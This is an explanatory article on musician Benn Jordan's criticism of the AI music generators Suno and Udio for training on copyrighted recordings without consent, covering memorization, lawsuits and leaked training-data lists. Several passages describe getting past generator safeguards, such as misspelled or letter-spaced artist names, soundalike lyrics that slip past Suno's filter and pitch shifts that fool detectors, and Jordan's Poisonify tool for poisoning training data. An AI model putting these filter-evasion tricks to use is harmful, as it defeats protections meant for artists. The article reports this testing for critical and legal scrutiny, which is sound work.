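# Benn Jordan's critique of Suno and Udio over training data and artists' consent

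## Benn Jordan, Suno and Udio: the background

Benn Jordan is an American musician, born in Chicago in 1979, who records mostly as The Flashbulb and runs a YouTube channel about sound, technology and the music business. He criticizes Suno and Udio, two AI music generators that turn a text prompt or uploaded audio into a finished recording. Jordan argues that both companies trained their systems on copyrighted recordings without permission, and that they should have asked the artists and paid them. Such systems learn from recordings, lyrics and descriptions, which are called training data, and much of the dispute is about where the two companies got theirs.

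### Jordan's career

Jordan began releasing instrumental music on small labels in the 1990s. Most of his records as The Flashbulb are electronic, with fast, intricate drum programming under melodies he often plays on guitar. Part of his income has come from licensing and commissions. Dove used one of his tracks in its 2006 "Evolution" advertisement, and the Adler Planetarium in Chicago commissioned several scores from him.

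When Sublight Records, which had released his albums, shut down in 2007, Jordan bought back the licences to his earlier music instead of signing another contract. He released his next album, *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life*, on his own label, Alphabasic. On the day of release, he uploaded it to piracy sites with a note telling downloaders how to support him if they wanted to. He also advised the online music shop Bandcamp before its launch, according to the notes to a podcast interview, Chartable's *MBP #134 Benn Jordan*. He started his YouTube channel after moving to the Atlanta area.

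In a 2010 interview with TorrentFreak, a news site about file sharing, Jordan complained that copyright in its current state "holds information at ransom for monetary value". His objection to unlicensed training can therefore hardly rest on the idea that all copying is theft. The two positions are consistent if what matters is whether the artist agrees to the copying, since Jordan chose to give that album away.

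### The 2023 video and Voice-Swap

Jordan came to music AI as a user. Around 2016 he was working with Magenta, Google's research project on making music and art with machine learning. He later discussed the harm the generators do in an interview that the podcast Hyperfixed recorded and Twenty Thousand Hertz rebroadcast in *The Poop Song Conspiracy* (2026). Even there, he called the step from prompt to song "a pretty rad magic trick".

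In September 2023 Jordan joined Voice-Swap, an AI company that sells software for rendering a user's vocal in the voice of a singer on its roster. McGlynn (2023), in *Watch Benn Jordan's new video on AI and Voice-Swap*, announced on the company's blog that Jordan had become its Creative Director and had made a video about AI voices as part of joining. The video's description, which survives in TheTVDB's entry for *How We DRASTICALLY Improved AI Vocals* (2023), promises "a massive quality bump when you build a system that pays creators".

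The company had designed its business around that idea. Voice-Swap said it worked directly with the singers to make its training data, split subscription revenue 50/50 with artists, and added an audio watermark to each output so it could trace a file back to the user who made it. Its chief executive is Dan Stein, who records as DJ Fresh. Voice-Swap's *Meet Our Team* page still listed Jordan as Creative Director in June 2026.

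Jordan therefore had a working example of paid-for training data before the argument over Suno and Udio began. He also had a position at a company that sells the alternative, so he may have had a commercial interest in recommending it. The claim about quality is plausible, since clean, isolated vocals recorded for the purpose will give a model better material than vocals pulled out of finished songs. But that claim is only about voices, and a generator that can produce any genre on request needs a very large body of finished music. Asking everyone who made that music for consent would be a much larger task than getting the agreement of Voice-Swap's roster of singers.

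Jordan has also criticised AI tools for reasons other than consent. For *We Proved It*, a 2024 video on automated mastering (the final adjustment of a track before release), he surveyed 472 people in a double-blind test. The video's full title, as listed by TheTVDB, includes his conclusion that "AI Mastering Is A Waste Of Money".

### Suno and Udio

Four former colleagues from Kensho, a financial technology company, founded Suno in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2022, according to Contrary Research's company profile. At Kensho they had worked on speech recognition for recordings such as earnings calls, and all four were musicians, according to the AI podcast Latent Space. Mikey Shulman, the chief executive, said in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a podcast interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that the founders first assumed generating music would take far more computing power than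 they could get, and planned a company to analyse audio instead. Then, he said, they found a much more efficient way of compressing sound. The first version made clips of about 12 seconds and did not always sing the words it was given. Suno offered a later version through the chat service Discord and moved to its own website at the end of 2023.

D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI* notes that Uncharted Labs makes Udio. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company, which opened Udio to the public in April 2024. *Songs Made to Order*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described Suno and Udio as close equivalents at that point. A user typed a request and got back two full-band productions with lyrics, vocals and instrumental solos. Users could also supply their own lyrics.

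Shulman's interviewer at Sequoia put Suno's annualized revenue at $300 million. He said that on any given day, 90 percent of the people on Suno make something, mostly for their own enjoyment, and that professionals use it for parts of tracks that then reach the charts.

Suno has changed its product since Jordan's main criticisms, so anything he found in 2024 or 2025 concerns earlier models. Suno released version 6 on 9 September 2026 and retired those models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). Suno's product chief said that the company had trained version 6 from scratch on different data, consisting of material licensed from partners, including Warner, BMG and Believe, and users' preferences between the two versions of each song. The training data contains nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno presents version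 6 as a licensed model, meaning one trained only on recordings whose owners have agreed.

### How a generator learns

Training starts with recordings and text that gives their genre, mood, instruments and lyrics. The text lets the system connect a phrase like "90s hip-hop" with the sounds that tend to go with it.

The next problem is the size of digital audio, which is a long series of measurements of a sound wave. Shulman gives Suno's rate as 48,000 measurements a second, so a three-minute song is about 8.6 million numbers, or twice that in stereo. That is too long a sequence for a model to handle directly, so developers first train a neural audio codec, which is a pair of networks. One compresses the sound into a short series of codes, and the other turns the codes back into sound. *Neural audio codecs*, an explainer from the French AI laboratory Kyutai, calls this the standard way of getting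 audio into and out of language models. Each code, or token, stands for a small slice of sound. If a codec produced 50 tokens a second, the three-minute song would shrink to 9,000 tokens. In an interview with the newsletter writer Peter Yang, Suno likened its method to an MP3 codec that yields discrete units.

What remains is to train a model on the tokens. Sound On Sound's *How AI Music Works* describes two main approaches and says that most commercial services combine them. An autoregressive model works like the predictive text on a phone. Given the description c and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole song is the product of these steps:

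p(song | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

During training, the program compares each prediction with the token that came next in the recording. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.69 if p was 0.5, about 0.11 if p was 0.9, and zero if p was 1. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the penalty slightly, and repeats this many times.

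The other approach is diffusion. The program adds random noise to the compact form of a recording, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new piece, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the prompt to guide each step.

Shulman says Suno chose autoregression because it wanted whole songs that tell a story, even though its early audio was less crisp than its competitors'. He also says the company deliberately built no musical theory into the model, such as the twelve tones of Western music or the distinction between voices and instruments. When a user asks for an upbeat 90s hip-hop track about a road trip, ordinary language models write the lyrics and expand the style into more detailed cues, and the music model turns both into sound. Suno then feeds users' preferences back into training.

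Jordan has explained the process as a machine reading pictures of sound. These pictures are spectrograms, which plot time along one axis and pitch along the other, with brightness showing loudness. This works well enough as an introduction, and some systems do use spectrograms. But if Shulman's account is right, it is too simple for Suno, which represents the sound wave as learned codes and predicts them in order. The difference does not affect the question of permission, because the developer has to copy the recording to learn from it either way.

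In its interviews, Suno doesn't say which recordings it used, which is the most important information here. In 2024 Nieman Lab observed that neither Suno nor Udio had made its training datasets public and that both were vague about their sources. Suno has since admitted in court that it took audio from YouTube. Jordan calls the inside of these systems "a black box", which fairly describes the parameters, since even their makers struggle to interpret them. But it would be a poor excuse for silence about the training data, because a company can keep a list of the files it copied without understanding how its model uses them.

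### Imitating a style and reproducing a song

A generator does not look up songs in a library when it answers a prompt. What it keeps is the parameters, and these mostly capture patterns that many recordings share, such as where a snare drum falls in breakcore or how a country chorus tends to resolve. Some rough arithmetic shows why it could not keep everything. A million three-minute songs, as compressed files at 128 kilobits per second, take up about 2.9 terabytes. A model with a billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that. (The sizes are illustrative, but Shulman does say that music models are "pretty small".)

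The same arithmetic allows for exceptions, since 2 gigabytes would hold nearly 700 of those files. Training also favors exact recall where it is possible, because the penalty for a given song reaches zero only when the model predicts every token of it with certainty, which amounts to playing it back. Training on all the other songs usually prevents this, but the effect is weaker for a famous song that appears many times in the data, on albums, compilations and live recordings. A prompt can also make one song by far the likeliest continuation, for instance by combining the lyrics of a hit with its genre and decade. Researchers call this kind of recall memorization.

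In June 2024, record labels that were suing Suno and Udio published prompts that had produced close versions of famous songs. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Listen to the AI-generated ripoff songs that got Udio and Suno sued* that the originals were "almost certainly" in the training data, and he found a compilation of the results pretty damning. The labels were looking for matches, though, so their examples show that a generator can reproduce recognisable parts of a song, but not how often it does so for someone who isn't trying.

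### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song usually has two copyrights. One covers the composition, which is the melody and words, and normally belongs to the songwriter or a music publisher. The other covers the recording of a specific performance and often belongs to a label. A musician who writes, performs and self-releases music, as Jordan does on Alphabasic, can hold both.

US law treats sound recordings and compositions differently when it comes to imitation. The right in a sound recording covers only the actual recorded sounds, so it does not stop anyone from making a soundalike, a new recording that imitates an artist's style or a known song without reusing the original audio. A soundalike can still infringe the composition if it takes a protected melody or lyric, but nobody owns a general style. An output that merely resembles The Flashbulb's music may therefore infringe neither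 right. To train a system, however, the developer copies the recording itself, and the composition along with it, before the system produces any music. The lawsuits are about whether the law excuses that copying.

### Jordan's videos and interviews, 2023 to 2026

Most of the video dates below come from TheTVDB, an online catalogue of television and web series. Jordan's videos in 2026 have moved towards surveillance cameras, data centres and robot dogs, and no title in TheTVDB's list for January to May mentions AI music.

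- **4 September 2023:** *How We DRASTICALLY Improved AI Vocals*, the Voice-Swap video (18 minutes).
- **2024:** interview with Ari Herstand on the *New Music Business* podcast. The episode notes on Podfriend mention streaming fraud, the ethics of AI in music and how to create ethical AI models.
- **11 December 2024:** *PSA - Musicians Are Being Misled Out Of Their AI Rights* (3 minutes). It addresses artists' AI rights in general, and its title names neither Suno nor Udio. Jordan's description in TheTVDB's entry for *PSA* (2024) calls it "probably the most important message I have" for artists that year.
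- **5 January 2025:** *Using AI To Detect AI Music (and other music industry data-porn)* (20 minutes). TheTVDB's entry for the video (2025) lists telling human-made music from AI music among its subjects, alongside streaming pay and copyright problems in sample libraries.
- **13 April 2025:** *The Art Of Poison-Pilling Music Files* (28 minutes), on altering audio so that it spoils a model's training. The music technology site CDM saw promise in the approach but thought it "not ready for prime time yet".
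- **Apparently the second half of 2025:** the Hyperfixed interview, in which Jordan describes typing his own name into Udio. Twenty Thousand Hertz rebroadcast it on 11 May 2026, the date given by the podcast index StationLM.

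## The evidence that copyrighted recordings were used

Until August 2024, outsiders had to infer what Suno and Udio had trained on by studying the music they produced. Jordan, the record labels and other critics tried this, with uneven results. Since then Suno has described its training data in court, the labels have searched that data, and a hacker has leaked some of the company's code. There is much less direct evidence about Udio.

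### Jordan's name test

In an interview that Twenty Thousand Hertz replayed, Jordan recalled typing his own name into Udio and hearing "really crappy music" that seemed inspired by his own. He named only Udio there, but he had named both services on the podcast kill switch in July 2025.

The test is suggestive but weak. Jordan attributes the likeness to Udio's model having learned from his recordings, but a language model that has read about him could also turn his name into a description of his style, much as Suno's language models expand a prompt. A music model could then follow that description without having processed any of his records. Most copies of his music probably carry the name The Flashbulb, not "Benn Jordan". He also judged the likeness himself, knowing what he had typed.

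A fairer test would mix songs generated from prompts using Jordan's name, "The Flashbulb", similar artists' names and invented names. Listeners who know his music would then try to pick out the songs prompted with his name or alias, without seeing the prompts. Jordan ran a similar test for his mastering video.

Suno said in 2026 that artist names are not a category of its training metadata, the text paired with each recording. If that is right, a name typed into Suno matches no label in that metadata. But a model can learn an artist's sound from recordings that aren't labeled with the artist's name, and a user can prompt for that sound by describing it. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) cites a method by a researcher named Coelho that builds a prompt for an artist from tags in public metadata, though the evidence that it reproduces the artist's quirks is anecdotal. Suno's statement is therefore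 a reason to doubt tests that prompt Suno with artists' names, but not a reason to think that Suno left Jordan's records out of its training data.

### Outputs that imitate known songs

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and critic of unlicensed training, published experiments with Suno's version 3 in Music Business Worldwide in April 2024. Suno refused prompts that named famous artists, but it accepted the misspelling in "a rap song by an artist called beminem" and produced a voice that sounded to him like Eminem. In other tests, he entered the lyrics himself. When he used the words of "Bohemian Rhapsody" and gave the style as "70s british rock", Suno produced the "Galileo" line at similar pitches and in a similar register to Queen's. Most of his examples came from the first two songs Suno made for a prompt.

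The labels did the same thing on a larger scale before they sued in June 2024. They prompted Suno with the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of 1950s rock and roll, and got 29 outputs that they consider close to Chuck Berry's record. They also got a near copy of the opening of "Rock Around the Clock" by using the prompt "1954 rock and roll bill haley comets" with the song's lyrics. Universal and Sony set the notes of each original beside those of the output in UMG Recordings' proposed *Second Amended Complaint* (2026).

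404 Media described two examples from the parallel suit against Udio. One prompt spelled Mariah Carey's name with a space between each letter and added a few words about genre, holidays and vocal range. Udio returned a near-identical "All I Want for Christmas Is You". The other prompt, "pop punk American alternative rock California 2004 rob cavallo", produced a song containing the whole first verse of Green Day's "American Idiot", which Cavallo co-produced. The generated song's chorus is the "quick brown fox" typing exercise, which suggests that the labels had entered the lyrics themselves.

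These prompts are very leading, which short descriptions of them can hide. Universal and Sony say the prompt "70s pop" produced "Prancing Queen", whose vocals they think even a devoted ABBA fan could hardly tell from the band's. Newton-Rex describes what is apparently the same song, but he had also entered the complete lyrics of "Dancing Queen".

Some of the resemblance may come from the prompt. Matching words prove nothing if the tester supplied them, and they prove little about recordings if a separate language model wrote them. Garrett Shorr, a teacher, got Suno to sing the first line of Metallica's "Fuel", but OpenAI's software was writing Suno's lyrics at the time, so the line may well have come from that software. Lyrics also determine some of the rhythm, because they fix the number of syllables and where most of the stresses fall.

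Lyrics don't determine a song's pitches. A composer who had never heard "Bohemian Rhapsody" could set "Galileo" to notes in many ways, and would be very unlikely to arrive at Queen's. The lyrics seem to prompt the model to reproduce a song it has memorized. *Ghost in the Encoder* summarizes 2025 experiments in which Roh and colleagues got an open model, YuE, to copy songs by giving it the exact lyrics. They also got past Suno's lyric filter with words that sounded like the originals but meant something else. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) attributes this to a link in the models between patterns of syllables and the songs they have memorized. If that is right, pasted lyrics reproduce a song only because the model has already memorized it.

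Some of Newton-Rex's matches are much stronger evidence than others. He counts as a match three opening notes shared with ABBA's "The Winner Takes It All", which could easily be coincidence. He also got nearly the same chords as "I Will Survive" under the words of a Rick Astley hit, but those chords follow the circle of fifths, as they do in many songs. The longer melodic matches are harder to explain as coincidence.

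The labels are suing over sound recordings, but a melody belongs to the composition. Suno could have learned even a perfectly reproduced melody from a cover or a karaoke track. The imitated voices are stronger evidence that Suno trained on the original recordings, although Newton-Rex conceded that a collection of good soundalikes could explain those too. It would be odd, though, for a collection to include convincing imitations of Eminem, ABBA, Oasis and Blink-182 but none of the originals.

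Suno did not answer Music Business Worldwide's request for comment on Newton-Rex's findings. Two years later, Alex Reisner asked the company about the labels' examples while reporting *The Millions of Songs Mashed Into AI-Generated Music* for The Atlantic. A Suno spokesperson, Rachel Racusen, referred to the company's safeguards and to a post in which its product chief wrote that reproductions of training data "should not happen". This response doesn't explain why they did happen or address the labels' argument. The labels offer the outputs as evidence of what Suno copied, and are not currently claiming that the outputs themselves infringe their rights.

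### Producer tags

A producer tag is a short spoken or sung signature that a producer puts in a track. It can be better evidence than a melody that a recording was used, because the tag isn't part of the written song and a cover version would normally leave it out.

Universal and Sony cite a Suno output called "Rains of Castamere". It opens with the producer CashMoneyAP's tag, although his name was not in the prompt, and the labels say the same tag is on their recordings by DaBaby and Pop Smoke. Their other example begins with Jason Derulo's name, sung much as he sings it on his records. This is weaker evidence because the output is titled "Jason Derulo", so whoever made it may have asked for him.

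Newton-Rex also relayed two cases from other people. Andrew Rapier noticed what sounds like a tag for "Geo Beats" in a Suno song whose lyrics did not include it. An anonymous user who asked for an instrumental in the style "chicago drill" got a track with a voice near the start saying "It's Yung Slim". Yung Slim is a real artist, and the bass line matches the one in his song "Dead One". This is probably the most persuasive output, since the user supplied no name or lyrics. A model could learn "Johnny B. Goode" from hundreds of cover versions, but it is hard to see where it would get a little-known rapper's spoken introduction except from his own recordings.

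A producer's tag doesn't identify a particular recording. Producers put the same tag on many beats and sell them to different artists, so the CashMoneyAP tag might not have come from a record that Universal or Sony owns.

The evidence also depends on what the user put in. In 2025 the producer K Fresh's tag turned up in music that Timbaland had made with Suno. The tag came from audio uploaded to the service, so the case is not evidence about training. Suno introduced Covers, which reworks a recording the user uploads, in November 2024. Newton-Rex and the labels published their examples before then, but anyone who finds a tag in a newer Suno song has to rule out an upload before treating it as evidence of training.

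### Compression traces

Jordan's most technical evidence is the detector he presented in January 2025. Streaming services use lossy compression, which shrinks audio files by discarding detail that listeners barely hear and leaves measurable traces. Jordan reasoned that a generator trained on compressed music would reproduce these traces. Rare Form Audio's *Benn Jordan Develops Algorithm to Detect AI-Generated Music with 100% Accuracy* names YouTube, Spotify and SoundCloud as the likely sources of that music.

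According to Music 3.0's *This Could Be The Algorithm That Frees Us From AI-Generated Music* (2025), the detector had so far recognized Suno songs 100% of the time. Jordan kept the details of the method secret so that the AI companies could not work around it. He also collected 560 of Suno's top songs and found that all but 11 were earning money on streaming services. For Hyperfixed, he ran four novelty songs through the detector, and it flagged one as Suno's.

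A perfect score on Suno songs is less impressive if the detector also flags human-made music, because a detector that flagged everything would get the same score. Even a detector that made no mistakes could still be detecting something other than compressed training data.

Researchers at the streaming service Deezer described a rival explanation in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). Many generators turn their codes back into sound with layers called deconvolutions. A layer that multiplies the number of values by k first inserts k − 1 zeros after each value, then smooths the result with a filter learned in training. Inserting the zeros repeats the signal's spectrum at regular intervals, and the strong component at zero frequency reappears as a row of small peaks. If f values a second enter the layer, the peaks fall at

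0, f, 2f, …, ⌊k/2⌋ × f

where ⌊k/2⌋ is half of k, rounded down. For example, a layer that takes in 6,000 values a second and multiplies them by eight puts out 48,000, with peaks at 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 kHz. A further layer copies those peaks along with the rest of the spectrum. The smoothing filter is usually too short to remove them.

The training music does not come into this formula. As Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, recount, the Deezer researchers trained the same design on three different music collections, and the peaks stayed in the same places. The researchers also found such peaks in music from Suno and Udio, and a simple detector that looked only for them was more than 99% accurate in several tests. (Detectors of this general kind are easy to fool. Shifting the pitch of the audio cut the accuracy of another one to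 between 1 and 3%.)

A detector can therefore recognize Suno's music almost perfectly without revealing anything about what Suno trained on. Jordan's detector is an AI model, and it may rely on the peaks without his knowing. He could still be right, since a generator trained only on music missing the faintest detail may well learn to leave that detail out, and one file can contain both kinds of trace. To find out, someone would have to train the same generator twice, once on lossless recordings and once on compressed copies of them, and test whether the detector can tell the results apart.

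Even then, the traces would show the files' format but not whether anyone had agreed to their use. The Free Music Archive collection, which AI researchers share, comes as MP3s, and a label could also send licensed music in a compressed format. Suno did take a great deal of music from YouTube, as Jordan supposed, but the proof comes from other sources.

### Suno's admission and the labels' search

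In an August 2024 court filing, Suno stated that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, or tens of millions of recordings. A collection that broad almost certainly included commercial releases. Suno argues that its copying was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying of protected work without permission.

The filing did not specify which recordings Suno had copied. During the lawsuit, the labels' representatives inspected Suno's code and training data in secured rooms at the offices of Suno's lawyers. They made an audio fingerprint, a short numerical signature of the sound, for each file and had the content-recognition company Audible Magic compare these with fingerprints of known recordings. Suno itself uses Audible Magic to check users' uploads. Universal and Sony say they found millions of files that matched recordings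 they or their affiliates control, and they chose to sue over about 60,304 works.

This claim comes from a proposed complaint filed on 21 May 2026, so it is one side's account, but it is specific and Suno can check it against files it holds. A fingerprint also identifies a particular recording, which removes the doubt about covers and soundalikes. The labels also allege that Suno downloaded the music with YT-DL and YT-DLP, two programs for saving YouTube audio, and they cite one of Suno's written answers in the case. Saving a permanent copy from a service meant only for streaming is known as stream ripping.

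### The leaked code

In July 2026 a hacker gave journalists source code that appears to date from 2023 and 2024. According to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, one file recorded 2,013,545 music clips from YouTube Music. Another listed Suno's datasets by length:

| Name in the code | Hours |
|---|---:|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 |
| youtube_music | 113,879 |
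| pond5_music | 62,117 |
| imslp | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | 17,615 |
| deezer | 12,287 |
| jamendo | 3,726 |
| free sound | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 |

These add up to 381,813 hours, or more than 43 years of audio. If "ytm" stands for YouTube Music, about 70% of it came from there. Dividing the 113,879 hours by the number of clips gives an average of about 3.4 minutes, so if the two figures describe the same collection, the "clips" were mostly whole songs. The list is probably incomplete, because at three minutes a song it comes to about 7.6 million songs, well short of the tens of millions in Suno's court filing.

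MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries* adds that the company apparently trained its vocal models on a cappella versions of songs from YouTube, and tried to download about a million hours of podcasts. In its reply to 404 Media, Suno did not dispute the figures. A spokesperson repeated that it had trained on "publicly available music files" and related metadata from third-party websites. The code shows what Suno was collecting, but not which files it used to train which model. Using recordings from a stock library such as Pond5 also raises different questions of permission from using a chart single on YouTube.

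### The Atlantic's databases

In June 2026, The Atlantic published Reisner's investigation with a search tool covering four datasets that circulate among AI developers. The largest has about 12 million tracks, another has 9 million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each. Many musicians first found their names in the datasets through this tool. CDM (2026) reported that the Berlin musician Hainbach found 151 of his songs in one of them.

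A result in this tool does not show that Suno or Udio used a song, because none of the four datasets has a confirmed connection to either company. Three of the datasets contain links to songs and not the audio, and Reisner could not establish who had used most of the four, though Google and Stability AI have used tracks from the Free Music Archive collection. The largest, LAION-DISCO-12M, came out in November 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Four music datasets holding millions of tracks are being shared*. The Suno models that Newton-Rex and the labels had tested by June of that year cannot have learned from it. An artist who gets no results may still have had their music used, since a company can collect music without using a public list.

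### Udio and The Flashbulb

The labels' fingerprint search and the leaked code both concern Suno. The public evidence about Udio consists mainly of the imitations in the labels' complaint and Udio's statement to the labels before the lawsuit, by their account, that training on copyrighted material was fair use. The labels treat the same argument from Suno as a tacit admission. The argument does suggest copying, but a company can argue that copying would have been lawful without conceding that it copied any particular song. Udio did not respond to Planet Money's request for comment for *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). It settled with Universal and Warner in late 2025, while Sony's case continued.

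There is no publicly known match between a Flashbulb recording and either company's training data. The labels searched for recordings that they or their affiliates control, so they would not have counted an album on Jordan's own label. A result for The Flashbulb in The Atlantic's tool would show only that developers had shared links to his music. The best reason to think Suno copied his music is the company's own description of what it took, because Jordan's records have been easy to find online for years and he put one of them on piracy sites himself. He has little evidence that Udio copied his music beyond the name test.

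## Jordan's case for consent, payment and disclosure

Jordan wants AI companies to pay musicians generally, so his argument doesn't depend on proving that Suno or Udio used his own records. In April 2026 he told the technology podcast Click Here, in the episode *Rage against the machine*, that "the idea is not to destroy AI", but to get musicians fairly compensated. He said he would count it as success if Suno started licensing music and paying for it.

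### What Jordan objects to

In the interview that Twenty Thousand Hertz replayed, Jordan says he doesn't care if someone types a generic request for glitchy breakcore and some of his music contributes to the output. But the result of his name test angered him, because Udio was selling what he took to be an imitation of him.

It is reasonable to distinguish a generic prompt from one that names Jordan. A generic prompt draws on what many breakcore producers have in common, and Jordan has no special claim to that. A user who types his name wants his music in particular, and the prompt is only worth typing because of the reputation he built. But copyright law doesn't make this distinction. It lets anyone imitate a style, and training involves the same copying whatever users later type.

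Udio could resolve the complaint about artists' names by blocking them, as Suno was already doing with famous ones in 2024, and still pay nobody. Jordan does want payment, so the complaint can't be his whole case. "I don't care" probably refers to his own small share in a generic song, and he can't waive payment for other musicians anyway.

### Competition and pay

Jordan complains that Udio sells its imitations "while my royalties go down on streaming networks every single year", and that people then upload generated songs to the same networks to compete with him. His survey of 560 top Suno songs supports the complaint about uploads, since nearly all of them were earning money on those networks, although a site's most popular songs are the most likely to be released there.

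Generated songs can cost a musician money because services like Spotify mostly pay from a shared pool. If the pool is R, and a musician gets s of the S streams on the service, that musician's music brings in R × s/S. Suppose generated songs add a further A streams without bringing in new subscribers. The musician's music now brings in

R × s/(S + A)

which is a loss of A/(S + A), exactly the generated songs' share of all streams. If they have 2% of the listening, everyone else loses 2%. A million generated songs that nobody plays would cost musicians almost nothing this way. Jordan would lose more if listeners played generated songs instead of his, for example on a playlist of background electronic music.

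Spotify also pays no recording royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months, so losing a few listeners can take a track's income to zero. The loss is only a few dollars per track, but it adds up for a musician with a long back catalog.

Jordan's own falling royalties are poor evidence that AI is to blame. In early 2024 his distributor, TuneCore, took down all his music because Spotify had accused him of fraud, according to Boing Boing's *musician suddenly blacklisted from major music stores by his own online distributor* (2024). Jordan denied it and asked for the evidence. *The Fight to Protect Music in the Age of AI* (2025), an unsigned blog post that quotes his Poisonify video at length, reports that he lost 100,000 monthly listeners before TuneCore restored most of the catalog. That loss could explain much of any fall in his royalties since then. Jordan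 also told the radio program Marketplace, for *How one musician fights back against AI training*, that he doesn't think AI music is much competition in quality. This is compatible with his complaint about streaming, because mediocre music can still get streams from people who aren't listening closely.

"I still enjoy making music all the time," Jordan said in the April 2025 video, "but I have entirely stopped releasing it." The pause was short, and by July listeners were reviewing a new Flashbulb album, *Papillon* (2025), on Sputnikmusic. CDM expected other musicians to stay off streaming services too, for fear that their music would be used to train AI. One musician who stops releasing music mostly hurts himself, but if enough of them stayed away, the AI companies would run short of new music.

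Jordan doesn't name a price in these interviews. An equal split with artists, like Voice-Swap's, would give them about $150 million a year at Suno's reported annualized revenue. If Suno divided that equally among, say, 30 million recordings, each would earn $5, though a real scheme would be unlikely to pay every recording the same. A musician with 300 recordings would get $1,500 a year, before any split between the owners of the recordings and the compositions. Few musicians could live on that, but it would be worth having, and many tracks earn less than $5 a year from streaming.

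### Consent

Jordan argues for opt-in consent, meaning that a company should use a work only after its artist or owner has agreed. He wants the companies to negotiate for original master files, the full-quality recordings that labels use to make the copies listeners hear. He welcomes the possibility that the companies will need better audio, because it would give musicians something to bargain with. Anyone can save a compressed copy from YouTube without speaking to the artist, but the master is usually on a drive that belongs to the artist or the label. If Jordan's detector does respond to compression, it would add to the pressure to negotiate, since a company would need cleaner recordings to evade it.

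Good audio is easier to get than this suggests, though. Many shops and some streaming services offer lossless copies, and a fan commenting on Jordan's 2010 TorrentFreak interview recommended the ones on Jordan's own site. A company could buy a lossless album for a few dollars. The purchase wouldn't include permission to train on it, but the companies used the compressed copies without permission too. Musicians would have more bargaining power if developers needed the separate recordings of each instrument, which shops rarely sell.

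Jordan also argues that asking artists for consent makes business sense. In the Poisonify video, he says improving the input data and working with vocalists is "way less expensive" than repeatedly retraining a base model. However, his experience is only with voices.

A company that seeks permission to train on music may get it from a label rather than the musician. AI Musicpreneur, summarizing a Billboard investigation from April 2026, says that Sony-owned B1 Recordings, Believe and BMG have put AI training clauses in recent contracts. Some artists have negotiated a right of approval, but it typically doesn't cover deals that license large parts of a label's catalog at once. Believe and BMG both supply music for Suno's version 6, so a licensed model could include work by performers who never personally agreed to it. Judging by its title, Jordan's December 2024 video covers a related problem,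 musicians being misled into giving up their AI rights. Most musicians in Suno's older training data were never offered an agreement, so their situation differs from that of a musician who formally consented without understanding the terms.

The distributor Symphonic now comes closer to what Jordan wants, with opt-in programs that let artists earn revenue by licensing their recordings, compositions and lyrics for AI training. But labels and managers can also opt in, so artists who have either still need to know what their contracts allow.

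### Disclosure

Musicians can't refuse a use of their work, or ask for payment, if they don't know about it. Jordan says companies often avoid saying what data they trained on because an honest answer could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. If he is right, the companies with the most to disclose have the strongest reason not to, so voluntary disclosure will accomplish little.

EU law requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*. If a music generator counts as such a model, the summary might reveal that it learned from YouTube, but musicians would still not know which songs it used. EU law also lets copyright holders opt out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Musicians have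 to find out about this rule and object in time, whereas opt-in consent would make the company responsible for getting their permission.

Labeling finished songs would help listeners more than it would help the musicians in the training data. Jordan told Marketplace that people look up the musicians they like because they want "that human element". If so, a listener who doesn't know that software made a song may value it for something it lacks. Jordan's detector could help services apply labels, but on Hyperfixed it was the host, Alex Goldman, who explicitly called for them. Goldman's example was The Velvet Sundown, an AI band that put out three albums within weeks and quickly reached a million streams on Spotify. Its listeners learned it was AI only after the band released an unconvincing group photo. Shortly after the interview, Spotify said it would start labeling AI music, including songs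 made partly by people.

### Poisonify

Jordan doesn't expect the companies to pay just because he asks, so he made Poisonify to pressure them. It adds noise that people can't hear but that makes a model mistake one instrument for another, so the file becomes useless or even harmful as training data. Processing an album takes about two weeks on high-end graphics processors and uses 242 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs $40 to $150 according to the blog post. Jordan told Click Here that he considers the tool a proof of concept and doesn't plan to release it, partly because it uses so much energy. He tested the altered music by asking finished models, including Suno's, to continue it, which shows that they misread the file but not that training on it would damage a model. Critics could also object that the companies will find a way to filter out the noise. Jordan accepts that he could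 start an arms race, but he thinks he wins if defending against such tools becomes so expensive that Suno would rather license music. At present, musicians would bear most of the cost, and no tool can protect recordings that a company has already copied.

### Jordan's earlier views on copyright

Jordan now wants AI companies to get permission, even though he put an album on piracy sites in 2008 and attacked copyright in 2010.

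According to Headphone Commute's *conversations with benn jordan* (2008), Jordan owned all the rights to *Soundtrack to a Vacant Life* and expected people to pirate it whatever he did. By uploading it himself, he could make sure that the files sounded good and carried his message about supporting him. Electric City's review of the album (2008) opens with the message's greeting: "Hello listener…downloader…pirate…pseudo-criminal…" A commenter there understood that anyone could share the album as long as the message went with it. Someone who gets a Flashbulb imitation from a music generator receives no such message and may never learn whose music it imitates.

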